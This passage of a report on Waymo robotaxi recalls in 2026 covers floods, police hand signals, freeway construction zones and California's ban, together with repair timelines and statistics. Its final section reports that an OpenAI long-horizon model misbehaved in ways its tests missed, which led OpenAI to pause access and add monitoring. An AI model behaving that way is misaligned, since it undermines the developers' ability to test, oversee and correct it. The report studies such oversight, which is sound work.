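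The best sign of a repair for floods came in September, when Waymo reopened in San Antonio after driving there for a few weeks without passengers. CultureMap San Antonio reported that the company had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain and had updated the software to detect floodwater better and change course. (It also reported that Waymo pulled all 3,791 cars off the road after the Atlanta incident. That is wrong, because the recall came before that incident and most of the cars stayed in service.)

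These updates may be the final remedy or part of it, but CultureMap San Antonio mentions no filing with NHTSA. The description also fits the recall poorly, because the San Antonio car had detected the water and better detection alone wouldn't make it stop. Better detection would help if that car had detected the water too late, or if the Atlanta car had missed it altogether. Waymo could settle the question by stating in an amended report whether its cars now stop.

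### The hidden police officer

Waymo filed the hand-signal recall on November 19, 2026, the same day as a recall about closed freeway lanes. The hand-signal recall came after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Claims Journal didn't report when or where the collision happened, what the car hit, or whether anyone was hurt.

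According to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻), the NHTSA notice describes a car that stops for an officer's signal but may not stay stopped, and could then enter the intersection without permission.

The recall covers 4,488 cars, a figure Rivers also gives. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one press report gave 3,871. NHTSA's letter about the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), has that number, so the press report probably reused an old figure.

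Waymo hasn't explained how the fault worked, but the sequence suggests a problem with memory:

1. The officer raises a hand, and the software recognizes the signal and stops the car.
2. A bus or truck passes between the car and the officer.
3. The officer drops out of the list of detected objects.
4. With no signal in view, the planning stage goes back to the ordinary rules, and the car moves off.

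A 40-foot bus passing at 10 miles an hour blocks the line of sight to an officer for almost three seconds. If the software repeats its cycle ten times a second, it runs about 27 cycles in a row without the officer in view.

The obvious repair is to make the software remember the officer's instruction, which requires a rule for when to forget it. If it remembers for only 10 seconds, a truck that stops in front of the car may hide the officer's spot for longer than that. If it remembers indefinitely, the car may block the intersection while it waits for an officer who has left. A better rule would depend on what the car can see. While a truck hides the spot where the officer stood, the instruction still applies. Once the car can see that nobody is there, it can start to move cautiously or ask remote staff, though they can be wrong, as the answer from Michigan in the school bus case showed.

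In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argued that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that companies will have to solve an enormous number of social situations. His examples include a car that loses sight of the person directing traffic and a person who waves cars through a red light but isn't a police officer. The second is a hard problem because the software has to judge who has authority. Losing sight of an officer is much easier to foresee, since large vehicles regularly pass through busy intersections and can block the car's view. Waymo could have tested for this by deleting the officer for a few seconds from recordings of police directing traffic.

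### Why the repairs differed

| | Flooded roads | Hand signals |
|---|---|---|
| First known event | April 20, 2026 | The collision, date not reported |
| First protective step | April 20 | None reported before the new software |
| First repaired car | None reported | September 17 or later |
| Last repaired car | None reported | November 6 |
| Decision to recall | April 24 | Not reported |
| Filing | May 1 | November 19 |

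The September date comes from the recall's scope, which covers only software older than the September 17, 2026 release, so that release seems to have included the repair. The collision probably happened before the release, but it could have happened afterwards to a car still waiting for the update. Either way, up to 50 days passed before the last car had the new software, about as long as the chain and gate repair took and far longer than the 12 days for school buses.

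Waymo would have struggled to keep its cars away from officers directing traffic by limiting where and when they drove. Rain can be forecast and low-lying roads can be mapped, but an officer can start directing traffic at any intersection after a crash or a power failure. Waymo could have avoided the streets around large events, where police publish their plans, and paused service during power cuts. Pausing service would also have reduced the risk of gridlock, which its cars had caused by stopping in traffic during San Francisco's outages in December 2025. But neither measure would have covered an officer at the scene of a crash.

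The main advantage of a software repair over a restriction is that it works wherever the car drives. It also needs no forecast, and the service can keep running. But Waymo had to find the fault, write and test a change, and accept that unrepaired cars would stay on the road for weeks. Waymo could have reduced that risk with a temporary rule requiring remote staff's approval before any car that had stopped for an officer moved again. This would have been slow and would itself have required a small software change, but cars encounter officers directing traffic rarely enough that Waymo could probably have managed it.

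One kind of repair is also easier for outsiders to check than the other. Anyone in San Francisco could see on November 23 whether Waymo's cars were on the streets. It is much harder to observe whether a car now stays put when a truck hides an officer. Police officers depend on the cars doing this, so their departments would benefit from seeing Waymo's test results.

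## Closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo tried three times in 2026 to stop its cars from driving into closed parts of freeways, and each time some cars did it again. It changed its operating procedures after the first events in April, its driving software in June, and its software again on November 6. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed with cones. Waymo filed two recalls over these events. The first, 26E035, covered 3,871 cars and led to the June repair. The second, 26E086, covers 4,488 cars and still had no final remedy at the end of November.

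Waymo started freeway service in November 2025, four months after NHTSA closed an investigation that had begun partly over construction zones, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Within a few months, its cars were driving into freeway construction zones. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the cars used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

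Mistakes are more dangerous on a freeway than in a parking lot. A car braking moderately needs about 450 feet to stop from 65 mph, compared with 67 feet from 25 mph. The people in a closed lane are also often on foot.

### Closed ramps in Phoenix

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo wrote in its recall report that the cars did not recognize the signs, and that all the construction zones had been planned in advance.

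The Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20, nine days after the first car and one day after the second group. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. Waymo didn't say whether the restriction applied outside Phoenix or when it ended. Its cars were driving on Bay Area freeways on May 18, so any restriction there lasted less than a month.

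Operational changes suit planned closures of a whole freeway. Highway departments usually announce these in advance, so Waymo can reroute its cars without changing how they drive. But when a crew closes one lane of four, the freeway stays open and a car's route may still run beside the cones, so the car has to keep out of the closed lane by itself.

### Seven cars between the cones

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area were traveling next to a closed lane and drove between the cones into it while construction was under way. Waymo's wording suggests a single closure, though the company didn't name the freeway or give the times.

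Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) includes a post in which Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". This is one frightened passenger's account, and Waymo hasn't confirmed the details. But the company later improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones, which is consistent with his claim about the police.

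Cars running the same software tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Two had hit the same towed pickup, and this time seven cars made the same mistake. If they arrived at the closed lanes over an evening rather than within a few minutes, the first one or two should have been enough warning for Waymo to route the others away.

On May 19 the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo could find and address the root causes. The pause started just before a holiday weekend, and SFist (2026) reported that passengers could no longer take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that trips took longer elsewhere too. The inconvenience was modest compared with the risk to road workers, and Waymo was right to act within a day.

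### Two ways to choose the closed lane

In its recall report, Waymo gave two reasons a car might enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed. The software could fail to recognize the zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described only the first reason, but the second is probably just as important.

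If a crew sets cones 100 feet apart along the edge of a closed lane, a car that treats each cone as a separate obstacle can drive between two of them without touching either. To stay out of the lane, the software has to recognize that the row of cones closes everything behind it.

The software also has to give that closure enough weight. A closed lane is often the emptiest space on the road, so any program that tries to keep its distance from other vehicles will tend to favor it. Waymo hasn't published how its planning stage compares such risks, but an example with invented numbers shows how each fault works. A car is driving beside a closed lane when a truck on its other side starts to merge into the car's lane. The car can brake hard and risk being hit from behind, or it can slip between the cones into the closed lane. Suppose the expected harm of braking is 8. The expected harm of entering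 the closed lane is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, multiplied by the harm it assigns to driving in a closed lane.

| | Probability that the lane is closed | Harm of driving in a closed lane | Expected harm of entering | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Brakes |
| Poor recognition | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Enters |
| Wrong priority | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Enters |

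The car takes the same path in the last two rows, so a bystander couldn't tell the faults apart. Waymo could, because the car's records should show whether the software had identified the closure. But the company linked the two causes with "and/or" and didn't say how many of the seven cars had each one. Slade's description of several lanes merging fits the wrong-priority case well, though a confusing merge could also make the cones harder to interpret. The Phoenix events look like recognition failures, since Waymo mentioned no other hazard there.

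If a truck is about to hit the car and the closed lane is empty, moving over may be the safest choice, so Waymo couldn't forbid its cars to enter closed lanes. The harm assigned to entering a closed lane should be high, but not so high that the car would crash rather than enter one.

### What Waymo changed in June

In a version of the recall report dated June 17, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without much detail. On July 2, after every car had the new software, it gave a fuller description of the remedy, which has six parts.

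Better recognition of construction zones addresses one cause, and giving those zones higher priority addresses the other. In the example, the first change raises the value for probability and the second raises the value for harm. Waymo needed to fix both faults because either one is enough to send a car into the lane.

The cars now also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This limits the damage if they enter one anyway. Acting on a suspicion makes sense because slowing down is much less harmful than hitting a worker. But a false alarm leaves a slow car on an open freeway, where someone could run into it from behind, and a car that doesn't detect a possible construction zone won't slow down.

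Waymo also improved how its cars respond to police cars and other emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The company didn't say what the cars now do differently.

The other two parts are operational. Waymo got better at identifying planned construction zones and keeping its cars out of them, which directly addresses the Phoenix events. This can't help when police close a lane after a crash, or when a crew closes a different lane from the one scheduled. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to assist a car that has entered a construction zone, which would have helped Slade but doesn't prevent cars from entering.

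| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | First car enters a construction zone in Phoenix | 0 |
| April 19 | Five more cars do so | 8 |
| April 20 | Field Safety Committee starts its review, which leads to a freeway restriction | 9 |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | 37 |
| May 19 | Committee restricts freeway driving again | 38 |
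| June 8 | Safety Board decides to recall | 58 |
| June 12 | Waymo files the recall report | 62 |
| June 16 | New software starts to reach the cars | 66 |
| June 25 | Freeway driving starts to resume | 75 |
| June 29 | Last car has the new software | 79 |

The filing date comes from NHTSA's letter. This time Waymo filed a day before the deadline. It resumed freeway driving four days before the last car had the new software. Presumably Waymo let only updated cars back on freeways, though it didn't say so.

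Passengers had to wait longer. Holt (2026) reported the restart on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann wrote a day later that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways in the coming days. Waymo may have spent the five weeks after June 25 driving without passengers or reopening other cities first. A gradual return was sensible after 13 cars had entered closed freeway lanes.

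### Eleven more entries

Waymo reported the next eight events in the public record between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 6 it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On November 9, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones for construction. Claims Journal reported that, according to Waymo, none of these events involved a collision or an injury.

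"Reduce exposure" sounds like a measure that keeps cars away from closures, such as better closure data or different routes. Such a measure would not have changed how a car responds to a closure Waymo doesn't know about. The three cars also may not have had the update yet, since these entries came only three days after it and the June software took 13 days to reach every car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits, focused on two incidents in the Bay Area. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dated this to November 5, so it could be one of the first eight events and separate from the three cars on November 9. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday, November 17,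 placed it in the previous week, which fits November 9 better. It is unclear from the public record whether three cars made this mistake once or twice within a week.

The other incident happened during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic, for instance so that a crew can clear debris. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dated this to November 6 and reported that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

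A traffic break is hard for software to interpret because there are no cones, signs or officer standing in the road with a raised hand. The car could have detected every police vehicle and still treated them as slow traffic to overtake. The June repair may not have helped, since it improved the response to emergency vehicles only where the car detected a possible construction zone. Press accounts of the two November recalls, on closed lanes and hand signals, don't describe a repair for traffic breaks either. If neither recall covers them, Waymo should say how it is dealing with them.

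### California's freeway ban

On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, a restriction that became public on November 17. It applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

In a statement that KQED quoted, department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones where people and equipment were present. He added that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of May 18. So the department acted both because of the incursions and because a repair had failed to stop them.

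Waymo said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. According to Potter, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

These are weak arguments. The spring and autumn recalls together list 24 entries into closed lanes in seven months, and several cars often made the same mistake on the same day. The crash comparison is of little use for freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves them out. The lack of collisions is good news, but 24 entries is a small sample. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would be about an 8 percent chance of seeing none in 24. The true risk per entry is probably lower than one in ten, but even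 one in fifty would be far too high with workers in the lane.

The ban was also proportionate. It did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets, and Potter reported that the company could keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. In 2023, the same department suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

Waymo then stopped freeway trips in the other states too, to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto. This was the right decision because the cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin had the same problem, whether or not California had authority over them. Waymo announced the halt on November 17. If it also began then, the cars kept using freeways in the other states for six days after California declared them an imminent hazard.

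Waymo was slower to restrict its freeway driving in the autumn than in the spring. In June it told eWeek that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving in May and proactively notified regulators. That restriction came one day after the seven cars entered the closure. Accounts of the autumn events mention the November 6 update but no freeway restriction before the state's order, which came 41 days after the first event. The autumn events may have looked less alarming at first because they were spread over several weeks. But Waymo had known since the spring that its cars could enter closed lanes, so it should have needed less evidence to restrict freeway driving again.

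### Whether the cause was the same

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19. For now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

| | Spring recall, 26E035 | Autumn recall, 26E086 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 13 | 11 |
| Dates | April 11, April 19 and May 18 | October 1 to November 6, and November 9 |
| Systems covered | 5th generation, 3,871 cars | 5th and 6th generation, 4,488 cars |
| Description of the fault | Failing to recognize the zone, or giving too much priority to other hazards | "Improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes |
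| Remedy | New software, closure data and remote assistance | None yet; cars stay off freeways |

The description of the autumn fault comes from Wilkins, who attributed it to the DMV but linked to the recall report, which is the more likely source. The description suggests that recognition was again a problem. "Failing to avoid" could mean that the software again ranked other hazards too high, or it could just describe what happened. The public record doesn't show whether the cause was the same.

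The simplest explanation is that the June repair helped but didn't go far enough. Closures are hard to recognize reliably because construction zones differ in their signs, cones, lighting and layout. In the example above, the car would still enter if the software gave the closure a probability of only 0.1, even with the priorities set correctly. The number of entries also depends on how many closures the cars pass. If the repair halved the chance of an entry at each closure and the cars passed twice as many closures, the number of entries would stay the same. Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage by month, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of entries per mile.

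A later update may instead have broken something that the June software did well. Waymo reported no entries between June 25, when freeway driving began to resume, and October 1, and then 11 in 40 days. A faulty release in September could have caused this pattern, just as a faulty release led to the school bus violations, but the evidence is weak. Many of the cars didn't carry passengers on freeways until around the end of July, and October 1 may be only the date from which Waymo searched its records.

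The newer 6th generation system could also be part of the answer. In June, Waymo limited the recall to 5th generation cars because no others could drive on freeways without a human driver. By November, the recall covered both generations. Any 6th generation cars in the autumn events would have started driverless freeway driving after the spring events, and Waymo would have had to make the June improvements work on a different system. Wilkins wrote that the autumn events involved both generations, though this may only reflect the scope of the recall.

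Waymo may have filed a new recall rather than amending the old one because it sees a different defect, or only because it had more cars and another generation to cover.

Each explanation calls for a different repair. If recognition is still too weak, Waymo needs more examples of unusual closures. If a later update caused the failures, Waymo could quickly restore the older behavior and should find out why its tests missed the change. If the problem is limited to the 6th generation cars, the others could return to the freeway sooner. Waymo could largely settle which explanation is right by publishing, for each of the 11 entries, the software version, the generation of the system and whether the car had detected the closure. NHTSA could ask for the same information by opening a recall query, as it did for school buses in the same month.

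Waymo was still working on a remedy on November 30, according to Rivers, and its cars remained off the freeways. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reported that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timeline.

The department hasn't published how much evidence it wants. Demonstrating a low failure rate takes a lot of driving. If Waymo's cars wrongly entered one closure in 1,000 on average, they would still have a 5 percent chance of handling 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake. Waymo can collect evidence on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it can add many more cases by running the new software on recordings of past closures. Those should include the 24 that its cars got wrong, but a repair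 that works only on those could fail again at the next unfamiliar closure.

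## How quickly the failures were diagnosed and fixed

Waymo began installing new software on its cars nine days after the towed-truck collisions and eight days after the utility pole crash. For the freeway construction zones, it began 66 days after the first car entered one. For the gates and chains, it began nearly two years after the first collision that NHTSA cited. The table counts the days from the first known event in each case.

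| Failure | First known event | First protective step | First repaired car | Last repaired car | Decision to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck | December 11, 2023 | 9 | 9 | 32 | 58 |
| Utility pole | May 21, 2024 | 8 or earlier | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| Gates and chains | December 4, 2022 | 704 or earlier | 704 | 753 | 879 |
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | 44 | 44 | 56 | 71 |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | 0 | None reported | None reported | 4 |
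| Freeway construction zones, spring | April 11, 2026 | 9 or later | 66 | 79 | 58 |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | October 1, 2026 | 36 | None yet | None yet | 49 or earlier |

In the last row, day 36 is the November 6 software update, after which three more cars entered closed lanes. Day 49 is the filing date, used because press accounts don't give the date of the Safety Board's decision. The table omits the hand-signal recall because the date of the collision that led to it isn't public.

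### Single collisions and scattered failures

The truck and pole failures each happened in one place, and the cars had recorded them. Engineers could probably replay the recordings, change the software until the simulated car avoided the obstacle, and check that the change hadn't broken anything else.

The 16 gate and chain collisions happened over two years and probably had several causes, so fixing one cause did little about the others. But 704 days is a poor measure of how hard the problem was, because Waymo didn't treat it as urgent. The first car was repaired 178 days after NHTSA opened its investigation.

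The school bus repair looks quick in the table because the table covers only one cause. Waymo took 44 days to correct the fault behind its 12 citations, but its cars kept passing buses for other reasons. The latest violation that the NTSB is examining happened on March 25, 2026, 184 days after the first known event and 128 days after the last car received the hotfix.

The flooded road failure doesn't fit the pattern. More than seven months later, Waymo has published no final remedy, even though this was a single event and the fault sounds simple, since the car detected the water and drove on anyway. Restricting where the cars drive may have made the repair less urgent. But Waymo had a strong incentive to reopen in San Antonio, so the likelier reason is that judging water is much harder than judging a pole.

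The pattern is based on two quick cases and a handful of slow ones. The quick repairs may also look more successful than they were, because a failure with a very rare trigger seldom recurs, even if the repair was incomplete.

Any given delay also matters more as the fleet grows. In the eight days before the pole repair began, 672 cars had the fault, for a total of about 5,400 car-days. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, so the 44 days before the school bus repair came to roughly 88,000 car-days, or 16 times as many.

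### Noticing the failure

Waymo noticed collisions almost at once. It told the Phoenix police about the towed truck the same day and discussed the crashes with NHTSA four days later. Two other failures were also hard to miss, since the car that hit the pole needed a tow and the car in San Antonio had been washed away.

Waymo took longer to recognize failures that didn't cause a collision. In the spring freeway case, the Field Safety Committee reviewed the first entry nine days later, and five more cars made the same mistake in the meantime. In the school bus case, Waymo's own monitoring found the first event, but the company didn't recognize its importance until October, and NHTSA learned of the problem from the news.

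In the other cases, it is harder to say who noticed the problem first. Waymo says it had identified the gate and chain problem before NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024, but gives no date. NHTSA worked from crash reports that Waymo had filed, so both had the same evidence, and the agency was the first to link the collisions publicly. In the autumn freeway case, Waymo evidently knew of some entries by November 6, when it updated its software, but California's regulators were the first to take the cars off the freeways. Nobody has reported who first noticed the hand-signal fault.

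### Diagnosis, repair and disclosure

The date of diagnosis is the hardest to establish. Only the school bus report gives a date for when engineers identified the fault, and only as "in October", between 9 and 38 days after the first event. In that case, noticing and finding the fault took much longer than deploying the fix.

Waymo took longer in the spring freeway case because its diagnosis was incomplete. Its first response dealt with planned closures. The committee made finding the root causes a condition for returning to freeways only on day 38, after seven more cars had entered closed lanes. New software began to reach the cars 28 days later.

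Waymo can update every car quickly, so the pace of an update depends mostly on how urgent it considers the repair and how carefully it wants to watch the new software on a few cars first. The size of the fleet has little effect. Waymo took 23 days to update 444 cars after the towed-truck collisions, 49 days to update 1,212 cars with the gate and chain release, and 13 days to update 3,871 cars in June 2026.

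Waymo filed its first four recalls after it had repaired the cars. It filed 4 days after the last car was repaired in the pole case, 23 days after in the school bus case, 32 in the towed-truck case and 137 in the gate and chain case. In the three slower filings, Waymo spent some of the time assessing how much risk the behavior posed. According to its school bus report, for example, the committee began studying comparative risk when it ordered the hotfix, and the Safety Board decided 33 days later.

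That is reasonable to study, but the public was waiting for the result. Waymo disclosed the towed-truck fault too late for drivers in Phoenix to use the information.

Waymo filed the flood and freeway recalls of 2026 before it had complete repairs, probably because these repairs took longer rather than because its policy had changed, since it filed the hand-signal recall after the update. Early filing is still more useful to outsiders. For example, a road crew that knows the cars may drive between its cones can park a truck across the lane.

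### How many clean miles prove a repair

The date of the last repair shows when Waymo finished installing the new software in its cars, but not whether the software works. Checking whether it works requires counting failures after the update, which takes a long time when the failure is rare.

Suppose a fault causes one event per 3 million miles on average. This rate is hypothetical, though it is close to the rough estimate for gates and chains before the repair. Suppose also that the fleet drives 2 million miles a week, the pace that NHTSA gave in October 2025. If the events are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in *m* million miles is:

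P(no events) = e^(−m/3)

For one week, *m* is 2 and the chance is 51 percent. An unrepaired fleet would therefore have a clean week about half the time, so a clean first week after an update is almost no evidence that the update worked.

To rule out the old failure rate with 95 percent confidence, the fleet has to drive far enough without a failure that an unrepaired fleet would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *m* = 3 × ln 20, or about 9 million miles, which the fleet drives in 4.5 weeks.

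This shows only that the rate has fallen, perhaps by very little. To show that it has fallen at least tenfold, to one event per 30 million miles, the fleet needs to drive 90 million miles without an event, which would take 45 weeks. A repair that cut the rate by exactly ten times would very probably fail this test, because the fleet would average three events over that distance and have only a 5 percent chance of none. To be likely to pass, a repair has to cut the rate by much more than tenfold.

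The test is still useful if one event occurs during it, but it takes longer. The fleet then needs about 14 million miles to rule out the old rate and 142 million, or 71 weeks, to show that the rate has fallen tenfold.

At today's pace of roughly four million miles a week, the fleet would need half as many weeks, but it would still drive the same number of miles and so expose the same number of people to a repair that doesn't work.

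The towed-truck repair has the longest record, more than 260 million miles without another recall over a towed vehicle, but that is not conclusive evidence that it worked. With only one known tow of this kind in the first 10 million miles, a 95 percent confidence interval for the earlier rate runs from about one in 2 million miles to one in 400 million. At the lowest rate in that range, an unrepaired fleet would have had about an even chance of driving 260 million miles without meeting another such tow.

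### Why clusters make it harder

The calculation assumes that one event does not make another more likely. This is often false in Waymo's fleet, because several cars running the same software can encounter the same situation on the same day. For example, the 13 freeway entries in the spring happened on only three dates.

Suppose events still average one per 3 million miles but come in groups of four, so that the fleet meets one group per 12 million miles. The clean runs then have to be four times as long:

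| | Independent events | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean week with no repair | 51% | 85% |
| Clean miles needed to rule out the old rate | 9 million (4.5 weeks) | 36 million (18 weeks) |
| Clean miles needed to show a tenfold fall | 90 million (45 weeks) | 360 million (180 weeks) |

Someone who ignored the grouping would conclude after 4.5 weeks without a failure that the old failure rate no longer applied. But an unrepaired fleet would have a 47 percent chance of going that long without one.

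Waymo's freeway record looks a little like this, with no entries in the 14 weeks after the June repair and then 11 in 40 days, though the cars were probably driving fewer freeway miles at first.

Miles driven are also evidence only if the situation that triggers the failure can occur during them. School buses don't run in July, streets don't flood in dry weather, and a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. The number of times the cars encountered the situation would be a better measure. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for school buses, but Waymo's answer isn't public.

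Waymo keeps changing its software, so a long run without a failure usually combines several versions, and the newest may have been in use for only a few days of it. According to Waymo, the August 2025 release broke previously working behavior around school buses, which no number of failure-free miles on older versions would have predicted.

### Gaps in the record

All the dates in the table except those in the last row come from reports that Waymo wrote. The company decides which event counts as the first, and choosing a later one makes its response look faster. There is no sign that Waymo has chosen dates for this reason, but outsiders usually can't check them.

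The lists of events may be incomplete too. Waymo wrote that its committee restricted freeway driving in May "considering these and other events" but did not describe the others, so there were at least 13 events in the spring.

Waymo left cause fields blank in its recall reports, which also makes it hard to test whether failures with one clear cause are quicker to fix. Waymo also sometimes combines changes in one release. The release with the school bus hotfix contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses, so even a clear fall in violations would not show which change had worked.

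The largest gap is that the table includes only failures that led to a recall. Waymo can correct a behavior without filing anything if it concludes that the behavior isn't a safety defect, and some failures are still under investigation. For example, Wilkins mentions cars driving into oncoming traffic, which none of the eight recalls covers.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and added to the gridlock, and the company paused its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo said it would update the software to give the cars information about outages, so they could proceed with less help.

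After Waymo's cars stopped in traffic during a power cut, the company changed the software of the whole fleet, much as it did in the recalled cases. But none of the eight recalls covers this failure, so no recall report gives the dates when the first and last cars received the change. Leaving it out of the recalls is defensible, since a stopped car is less likely to hurt anyone than one that drives past a school bus. Still, stranded cars can delay fire engines and ambulances, and a city planning for its next power cut would want to know whether the update works.

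On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. It told the agency about the crash the day it happened and filed the formal crash report on January 28, the same day NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation.

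NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact. Speed matters because a car braking moderately needs about 24 feet to stop from 15 miles an hour and 67 feet from 25. The software may have detected the child as soon as the SUV stopped hiding them and braked as designed, in which case the dispute would be about how fast the car should have been going beforehand. Unlike the defects in the table, that one would not involve a malfunction.

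Waymo has filed no recall over the collision. In late November, Claims Journal still listed separate investigations by NHTSA and the NTSB, with no outcome for either. NHTSA's broad investigation of Waymo took a little over 14 months, and at that pace its investigation of the collision would end around April 2027.

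## What the recalls show about correcting AI systems after release

AI companies often release a system to a few users first, watch for failures, correct them and then widen the release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this iterative deployment and argues that it makes AI safer. Waymo has worked in much the same way, and its recalls provide a public record of what failed and when the company corrected it, which most AI products lack.

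### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to expect AI to jump suddenly from toy systems to world-changing ones. In that case, experience with today's systems would be of little use, and it made sense to hold them back, as OpenAI at first did with its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so developers can learn from each one how to make the next safer. Real use reveals threats that laboratory tests miss, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI also wants several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, and it names autonomous vehicles among the fields that already work this way.

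OpenAI made the argument again in July 2026, after its staff had used a model that works alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a company also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

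OpenAI wrote that deployment "aids" safety, and that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. That is a weaker claim than saying gradual release and correction make a system safe. But a company that responds to each incident with an update is in effect asking the public to accept the stronger claim.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the document subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The autumn freeway failures give his objection some support, because Waymo's cars apparently stayed on freeways until California barred them.

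### Where the recalls support it

The utility pole case fits OpenAI's argument best. The failure was visible, recorded and mild, and Waymo owned every car, so it could finish updating the software within 13 days. Mild harm gives a company a few days to test a repair. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo had no software repair ready but restricted its cars the same day.

Growing gradually also helped limit the towed-truck fault to 444 cars, about a tenth as many as the fleet had in November 2026. But a small fleet drives fewer miles, so a gradual release tends to expose common faults early and rare ones only after the fleet has grown. For example, a fault that causes one event per 10 million miles has only about a 10 percent chance of showing up in the first million.

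Waymo reported no injuries from the failures behind seven of the eight recalls, and press accounts of the hand-signal collision don't report whether anyone was hurt. That is a good record, but iterative deployment didn't make these failures mild, and it works only if the first failure of each kind does little damage.

An Uber development car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the companies' programs. Waymo lasted long enough to file eight recalls partly because it was lucky to have no crash that bad early on, so judging the correction of AI systems after release by Waymo alone makes the method look better than it is.

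### Where they count against it

Iterative deployment depends on the company noticing its failures. Waymo noticed its collisions, but outsiders were often the first to publicize traffic violations that didn't cause a crash, as a bystander and Austin's school district did with the school buses.

A repair can also leave other causes of a failure in place. The school bus hotfix did not address wrong answers from remote staff, and Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes while running the June 2026 software.

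An update can also create a new fault, as the August 2025 release did in how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. "When you make a big change to software, you might find new problems," Koopman told Streetsblog (2026), adding that this was not hypothetical.

A simple model shows what this means in the long run. Suppose updates introduce *a* new faults a month, and the company has a chance *b* each month of finding and repairing any particular fault. If *N* is the number of hidden faults, then on average it changes each month by:

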